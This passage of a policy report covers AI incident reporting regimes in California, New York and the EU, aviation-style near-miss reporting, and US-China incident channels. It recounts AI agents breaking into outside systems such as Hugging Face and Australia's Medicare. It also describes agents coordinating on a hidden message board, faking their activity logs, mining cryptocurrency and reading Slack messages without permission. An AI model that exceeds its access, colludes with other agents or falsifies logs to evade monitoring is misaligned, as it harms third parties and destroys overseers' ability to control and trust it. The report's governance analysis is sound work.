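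The four versions of coordinated pausing would fall at different points on this scale. A company that hears a warning and decides on its own to pause runs less risk than one that has promised its rivals it will pause. Using a common auditor doesn't remove the risk if the companies have agreed with one another to follow the auditor's decision. A legal requirement to pause would be safest for the companies, because they would be obeying the government rather than keeping an agreement among themselves.

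American officials have so far been sceptical about a special antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leaders from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that genuine cooperation on safety is already legal.

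Kanter's argument is convincing for most warnings, but less so for a joint pause. Companies have reason to be careful even when officials reassure them, because private parties can also sue. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. The suit could make company lawyers more cautious about joint safety work, though it doesn't prove that any agreement existed. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether such cooperation needs special protection.

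Companies that want more certainty can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the damages that companies in some joint research projects might have to pay, though Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As Kitson describes it, their bill would help with many of the Forum's exchanges but would not clearly protect a company that told its rivals about a model's unprompted misbehaviour. Extending the exemption to such reports would remove one excuse for withholding them, without allowing companies to agree on when to release their models.

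## Reporting to governments, and the agent incidents of 2026

Exchanges between rival developers are voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require leading developers to report some incidents to an authority. The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into the systems of several outside organisations. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that California's law covered none of these cases.

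### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

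- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only deception can qualify without anyone being harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

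An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed the definitions by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million now send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of those assessments instead, usually every three months. The summaries could give the state early warning about an unreleased model, because developers must send them even if nothing has gone wrong. But they are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

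The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories but a 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

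The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the harm can be far smaller than a catastrophe. Developers can comply by following an optional code of practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the rules underlying the code until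 2 August 2026.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US federal institute, now called CAISI, test their models before and after release. An executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord that is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

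| | California | New York | European Union | Voluntary US arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer report? | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents | Nothing by law |
| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | No legal deadline |
| Do internal models count? | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | Yes, on the same terms | Not clearly | If the developer agrees |
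| Do near misses count? | Only some deception | Only some deception | Generally not | If the developer agrees |
| What must reach other developers? | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | No routine sharing of lessons | Nothing by law |

California and New York will each send their governor and legislators an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Suppose OpenAI had been obliged to report the Hugging Face breach and had done so on 20 July 2026, the day it traced the attack to its agents. The incident would have entered California's annual figures more than five months later. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so an open-weight rival might have caught up by then. The rival would also be unlikely to learn from aggregated figures what to test for.

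The laws also leave out many trailing developers as sources of information. A company whose model falls below California's computing threshold may report an incident but doesn't have to. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, was probably well below that threshold. The legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

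### How news of the incidents spread

The first public report came from Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that its systems had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, they had also faked parts of their activity logs.

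Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that one of the three models involved was internal. The UK AI Security Institute and Meta made their own disclosures in early August. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI published reports on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August.

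More past cases came to light in September. On 4 September, outside researchers reported the agents' posts on the German wiki, and later in the month Google confirmed a case from May. On 10 September, the Australian government learned that an AI agent had gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed or learned what | Time since the incident |
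|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July | 3–5 days |
| | | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 7–9 days |
| | | METR, Redwood and OpenAI published reports on 26 August | 44–46 days |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | 91–120 days for an April case |
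| German wiki | May | Outside researchers told the public on 4 September | 96–126 days |
| Google case | May | Google confirmed it in September | 93–152 days |

Hugging Face told the public within five days of the incident, while most of the other cases took about three months or longer to become public. Counting from the incident may overstate how long a developer kept quiet, because the developer may not have noticed the incident right away. For example, a developer could not have told Australia that its agent was in the Medicare system until the developer knew.

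Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, at least 46 days before Hugging Face's disclosure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

METR and Redwood could not settle it, because OpenAI limited their inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

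Even this restricted inquiry produced information that a rival developer could use. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a cybersecurity test's scoring program worked, whereas Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the test's answers. If METR is right, developers should not only protect the answers but also watch for agents that try to inspect the scoring program.

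### Whether one disclosure led to another

Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI identified its agents, and the incidents it covered had begun about three months earlier. The news from OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic to search its old logs. Meta and Google may have done the same, although Google's "confirmation" suggests that someone else raised its case first. The timing doesn't prove any of this, because a routine audit, a victim's complaint or a reporter's question could also uncover an old case.

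A company could clear this up by stating when it began its search and what prompted it. California could conveniently ask for this on its reporting form, which already has to include the date of an incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Adding a question about how the developer discovered the incident would show over time whether warnings from one company help others find problems.

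Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was involved in both the Meta and Google cases, so it could have passed a lesson from one client to the other. Its involvement doesn't show that it did, and a confidentiality clause could have prevented it from doing so. If Irregular learned of the Google case when it happened in May, it had at least two months to warn other clients before Meta's disclosure. To judge whether it used that time, one would need to know when it learned of each case and when it changed its tests.

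Developers could solve part of the problem by agreeing in advance that their evaluators can tell others about any test that goes wrong, as long as they don't name the company or the model. An evaluator could then tell its other clients, for example, that agents had reached a real network, and advise them to check their test environments.

### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His statement is consistent with most of the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

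The deception category is less clear. METR found that agents had used a hidden message board and faked some of their logs. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's evaluation was testing hacking skills. The state would therefore have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may not have had this evidence. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which does not settle the question about deception.

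New York's law would probably have led to the same result, because it uses the same categories. Its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference to an incident that developers didn't have to report.

OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A European developer with less advanced models, such as France's Mistral, therefore had no guarantee of learning what OpenAI had reported.

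California officials had to seek information after the event. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The bill's definition of a safety incident supports his view because it included some events that raised the risk of a critical harm without causing one, but the state would still have had to decide whether this breach raised that risk. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, so investigators might not have depended on OpenAI's permission.

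OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare case, but not a model that hides its mistakes from its own developer, because no third party is involved. A duty to monitor also helps outsiders only if the developer has to report what it finds to someone.

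### Aviation's confidential near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

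The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report near misses. Many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it therefore turned to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
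2. NASA's analysts look for urgent dangers and alert the FAA or others who can deal with them, without naming the reporter.
3. They remove identifying details and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which the reporter can keep as proof of filing.
4. They add the anonymous report to a public database, where anyone can look for patterns.

The FAA adds a safe harbour. It will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they report a violation within ten days, did not break the rules deliberately, and have no other violation on record in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

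AI companies in 2026 were in much the same position as United and TWA. A developer could learn from its own near miss and tighten its sandboxes, but the next company might make the same mistake. A body like NASA's could tell other companies what went wrong without naming the developer.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve, though, among a few leading developers than among hundreds of thousands of American pilots. A report describing a working jailbreak would also be far more useful to an attacker than an account of a misread landing chart, so an AI database would have to leave out some methods.

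Another difference is that individuals can report to NASA without their airline's permission. An AI equivalent could accept reports from engineers as well as companies. California already has a separate channel for certain employees of AI developers, and members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report itself, although the state is only required to review reports from developers.

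*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation, civilian nuclear power and risky life-science research as "security-critical" sectors, and borrows from how governments oversee the other three. The regime it proposes covers incidents after deployment, so it might have missed those involving agents that OpenAI was still testing. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define incidents more as aviation does, including events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

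### GovAI's recommendations

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief of 18 September would widen the duty to report to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. The 2026 cases support both, since OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In California, however, covering internal incidents would change little unless near misses counted too. SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, and the Hugging Face breach seems to have fallen outside it because it did too little harm.

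GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The restrictions on METR and Redwood are the best evidence that they are needed. An investigator appointed by an authority could have asked what OpenAI did after it noticed irregular activity in May. The investigator would need staff who understand frontier models, but many people with that expertise work for the companies under investigation or depend on them for access.

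Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew whose agents were attacking. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to the company that runs it. One option is to give every agent an identifier. An agent that can fake its logs might also fake its identifier, so the network that carries the agent's traffic should attach the identifier.

For the same reason, one of GovAI's most useful proposals is to specify what data developers must preserve. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows it has happened. A developer should keep at least some logs where its agents can't alter them. Storage costs would rise with the number of agents, so a law could require full records for a few months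 and summaries after that.

Another recommendation is to pilot safe harbours that reward candid, early reporting. The aviation rules suggest sensible limits. A developer might escape a penalty if it reported promptly and had not broken the rules deliberately, but not if its model had seriously harmed someone. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows whether the protection would persuade an AI company to report a problem that its rivals could exploit.

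GovAI's final recommendation is that developers plan fixes for failures, that someone check that the fixes are made, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. This would help trailing developers most. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, an authority could have advised every developer to check whether agents in separate tests could exchange messages, and to compare the agents' logs with records the agents couldn't change. This advice wouldn't help anyone build a better hacking model.

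Suppose a law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and gave the authority another 30 days to share the lesson with other developers. OpenAI made its discovery on 20 July, so other developers would have heard by 3 September, eight days after METR, Redwood and OpenAI voluntarily published their reports. The law would have helped more in the Medicare case. If the developer had noticed the access immediately, other developers would have heard by 2 August, 39 days before the Australian government did. A legal duty to report is therefore most useful for incidents that no victim or outside researcher has made public.

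### Cost, over-reporting and self-incrimination

Companies can object that reporting is expensive, especially if every government has its own forms and deadlines. From 2027, a developer could have three days to report an incident in New York, 15 in California and as few as two in the EU. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The direct costs are unlikely to be a problem for a leading developer, which has to investigate a serious incident anyway. Smaller developers could find them harder to afford, so a short form for near misses would be a reasonable compromise. New York plans to charge large developers for running its new office, so taxpayers should not have to pay for it.

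Over-reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum warns about, is a more serious problem. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra in 0.063% of its staff's coding tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million tasks a day would get about 630 flags a day, and few would deserve an official's attention.

A narrower trigger could deal with most of this. The law could require an individual report whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to a system outside the company, even if it did no damage. For less serious behaviour, the developer could give the authority quarterly totals and a few examples. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would each require a report, and the case of the model that read an employee's Slack messages without permission would be counted in the totals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats how incident information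 is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It expects incidents to become more frequent and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious ones.

The self-incrimination objection is that a company may have to hand over evidence against itself. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to refuse on this ground. The worry is mainly about fines and lawsuits. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from reporters and rivals but doesn't prevent the state from acting on them.

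The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes separately from the FAA, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI would let investigators publish what went wrong without deciding who should pay.

Even with such protection, companies may remain wary of written records. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, thinks that efforts to gather safety data have probably reached an impasse, and that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better. Lawyers might be more willing to approve a short report on a near miss if they understood what other developers could learn from it, particularly if the law already specified how an authority could use the report.

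## Channels between countries

When a developer files an incident report in California or Brussels, the authority that receives it normally does not pass it on. An AI agent got into Australia's Medicare system in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it for 84 days. Such a delay could be more dangerous between rival countries. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking on purpose.

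Channels between countries carry different things, and only some of them reach the companies that build models.

| What the channel carries | Main examples | Position in early December 2026 | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice | US-China incident channel | Agreed, with no published procedure | Governments |
| Routine technical exchange | US-China AI dialogue; joint tests by government institutes | One round of the dialogue confirmed; joint tests since 2024 | Governments, and some developers through them |
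| Common reporting formats | OECD framework; Singapore's pilot | Framework published; pilot proposed | Whoever adopts the format |
| Unofficial expert talks | Track II dialogues | Several running | Invited experts, including some company staff |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and they published no joint statement. The two sides held no second round under President Biden, although he and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

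The US and China took up AI again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI, as Elmgren and Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would also discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

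US and Chinese officials took four months to meet. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal left out chip export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, constructive and part of wider consultations on trade.

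After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments confirmed that they would set up an incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to continue the dialogue by November. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Its fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

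Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

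Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but this is much more general.

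Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue between officials. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives 27 November as the confirmed date of the next round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described that round as due in November. No public report appears to confirm that it took place, and neither government seems to have published results. The officials may have met quietly or may have waited for the leaders' next meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in December.

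Neither government seems to have published a definition of an incident, a list of contact points or a procedure. The available descriptions suggest a narrow scope. Stan reports that the American proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security, and 聯合新聞網 refers to a channel for major AI emergencies. Either wording could exclude most of the misbehaviour that developers have found in their own models. That misbehaviour is also what other developers could most easily test for.

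### Hotlines that went unanswered

The two countries already have a hotline between their leaders and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh, who work on international strategy at the think tank IAPS, give several reasons not to rely on them for AI. The people who answer may not understand the technical facts well enough to judge how serious they are. The military link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and an AI agent could do a great deal in that time. The two governments also have no shared definitions to use.

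Politics has been the biggest obstacle to using hotlines between the United States and China. China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. It also left the military link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

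A hotline should have been most useful at these moments. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, officials might also stay silent, because they might not want to seem to accept an innocent explanation before they had investigated, and better communications equipment wouldn't solve this.

Regular use of a channel might help. If technical staff exchange test messages every week, they know whom to expect at the other end, and an urgent message is less of a political event. Written messages also have an advantage over calls because the recipient can read one without publicly agreeing to talk. The US State Department already runs such a channel through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged written notifications with Moscow since 1988.

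Military contacts between the United States and China have recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Another group, on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, during the week of the Shenzhen summit. But progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

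### Two designs for an AI channel

IAPS has published two designs that try to avoid these problems. Elmgren and Koh propose a small channel for notifying the other country of urgent incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a broader standing dialogue called AIRID.

| | Elmgren and Koh's notification channel | Godek and Elmgren's AIRID |
|---|---|---|
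| Purpose | Quick notice of incidents, with routine exchanges to keep the channel working | Shared definitions, routine information, notification procedures and reviews after incidents |
| Scope | Technical facts about risks that both countries face | AI risks and incidents, and how each country governs AI |
| Hosts | State Department with CAISI; China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups |
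| Place of developers | Each government contacts its own | Industry representatives sit in the subgroups |
| Military matters | Civilian agencies run the channel | Subgroups cover military cybersecurity; existing defence channels cover weapons and other physical systems |

Elmgren and Koh's channel would be voluntary and commit the two sides only to communicating. It would cover accidents, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. It would not cover attacks by either government's forces, which the governments would handle elsewhere, and they would not use it to exchange intelligence or argue about who was responsible. A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

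The hosts in this design combine diplomatic and technical staff. CAISI already has testing agreements with the main American developers, so it could ask one of them what had happened and warn the others. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI and oversees security assessments before companies release models. China's foreign ministry would handle the diplomacy, though Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead so that messages reach technical experts sooner.

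Their definition of an incident covers only a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, particularly if it were still under way. An agent that quietly read files on a Chinese government server might not, because it had endangered nobody. Yet LaRoche worries about a similar case, and early notice could keep Beijing from mistaking it for espionage. It would be sensible to add any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's government or infrastructure systems, even if it does no damage.

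A near miss such as ROME's hidden tunnel would probably also fall outside the definition, since it did not require an urgent, large-scale response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a broader test that rates harm on a five-level scale and considers whether countries need to work together to contain the incident. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries may share. The paper also warns that some ways of designing such rules make authorities overlook serious cases. Requiring confirmed harm before sending an alert is an obvious example.

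If an emergency channel carried every near miss, people would soon stop treating its messages as urgent, so near misses fit better in AIRID's routine exchanges. With company engineers in the subgroups, lessons could also reach the people who train models without passing through several ministries. But an engineer might be reluctant to describe a failure in front of a rival and two governments. Chinese companies would also worry that American officials could use the account to argue for stricter chip controls.

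Godek and Elmgren base AIRID on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters. They see it as evidence that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the agreement's meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. That 20-month pause is several times longer than a trailing AI developer might need to catch up with the leaders.

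The two governments' actual arrangement differs from both designs. According to 聯合新聞網, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September round, and officials prepared the November one within the trade talks. Both men can reach their leaders quickly. But neither the Treasury nor a trade delegation is an obvious place to send urgent technical details of a runaway agent outside working hours, and a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

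### How much to expect from the talks

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two exchange technical lessons where they can. This requires much less trust than a treaty, since neither side has to check whether the other is keeping a promise. It also fits current practice, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American and British institutes separately test for many of the same dangers.

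Parallel work is less helpful when only one side has seen a danger. The November round was planned for 68 days after the September one. If an American developer found a new hacking capability just after the September meeting and waited until the November one to mention it, the warning would be delayed by more than two months. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so the delay could use up between about a third and more than half of the time before they catch up. Quarterly meetings may be enough for comparing test procedures, but warnings need a faster channel.

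Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump finds it easier to approve talks because Trump is confident the United States is ahead. This suggests talks might become harder if China caught up, which is when American developers would have the most to learn from Chinese ones.

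In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin suggests the two governments might next discuss what developers should have to do before releasing a system. If both countries required tests for the same dangers, developers in one could more easily act on a warning from the other, because they would already have the staff and tools to look for the problem.

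One objection sceptics raise is that talks will leak knowledge that helps a rival build more capable models. This is a weak objection to an emergency notice, which might contain little more than the time of an attack, the systems affected and how to recognise the agents. It is a stronger objection to a detailed exchange about testing. Bessent's plan to exchange good practice carries less risk if the officials discuss when and how thoroughly to test, but leave out the test questions and elicitation methods.

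Another concern is that China will ask for concessions before it takes part. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that it has done so with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, so that neither can treat the channel as a favour to the other. They point out that Claude Mythos Preview alarmed people in both countries, and that Xi has spoken of technological loss of control. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

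Leaving chip controls out of the September proposal was a good start, but chip controls and AI talks did not stay separate for long. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The summit still went ahead and promised more cooperation on AI, so the chip dispute has not stopped the talks yet, though an end to the truce would test them more.

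A third objection is that talks about incidents could grow into international control. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, supports the dialogue but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson also supports talks with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Both positions are compatible with a notification system that imposes no rules, but much less compatible with the "joint guardrails" Trump announced.

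Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That seems to describe American policy accurately. China could still accept a warning about an escaped agent, but the policy may make Chinese officials suspicious of requests for information about unreleased models.

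Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from national leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are officials who can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. A change of American president also replaces many of the senior officials involved. Elmgren and Koh agree that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because it will take time.

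### Joint tests and common forms

Government institutes have gone further with routine technical exchange than the two largest powers have with each other. A network that includes the British, American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes began joint tests in November 2024. In a third exercise, published in July 2025, teams from several countries tested AI agents in different languages, mainly to work out how to test agents consistently. Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led work on cybersecurity.

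Joint tests help the institutes understand each other's findings, but they are a slow way to warn anyone because the testers choose the model and the risks in advance. China is not a member of the network. Its developers can read what the institutes publish, but they do not take part in the earlier discussions, where an institute might mention something unusual it had just seen.

Governments that want to compare incidents also need to record them in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could lead to harm. *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident* presents these definitions as part of an emerging shared language. A near miss at a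 developer would usually be a hazard, so a country that adopted only the definition of an incident would not record it.

A common reporting format spreads information only if someone fills in the reports and the recipients pass on what they learn. On 28 October 2026, Singapore proposed an incident-reporting pilot to a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The pilot could be a first attempt to share reports as well as standardise them, if the participants agree to include near misses and to send the lessons to developers. Singapore is well placed to host it because it has working relations with both American and Chinese researchers.

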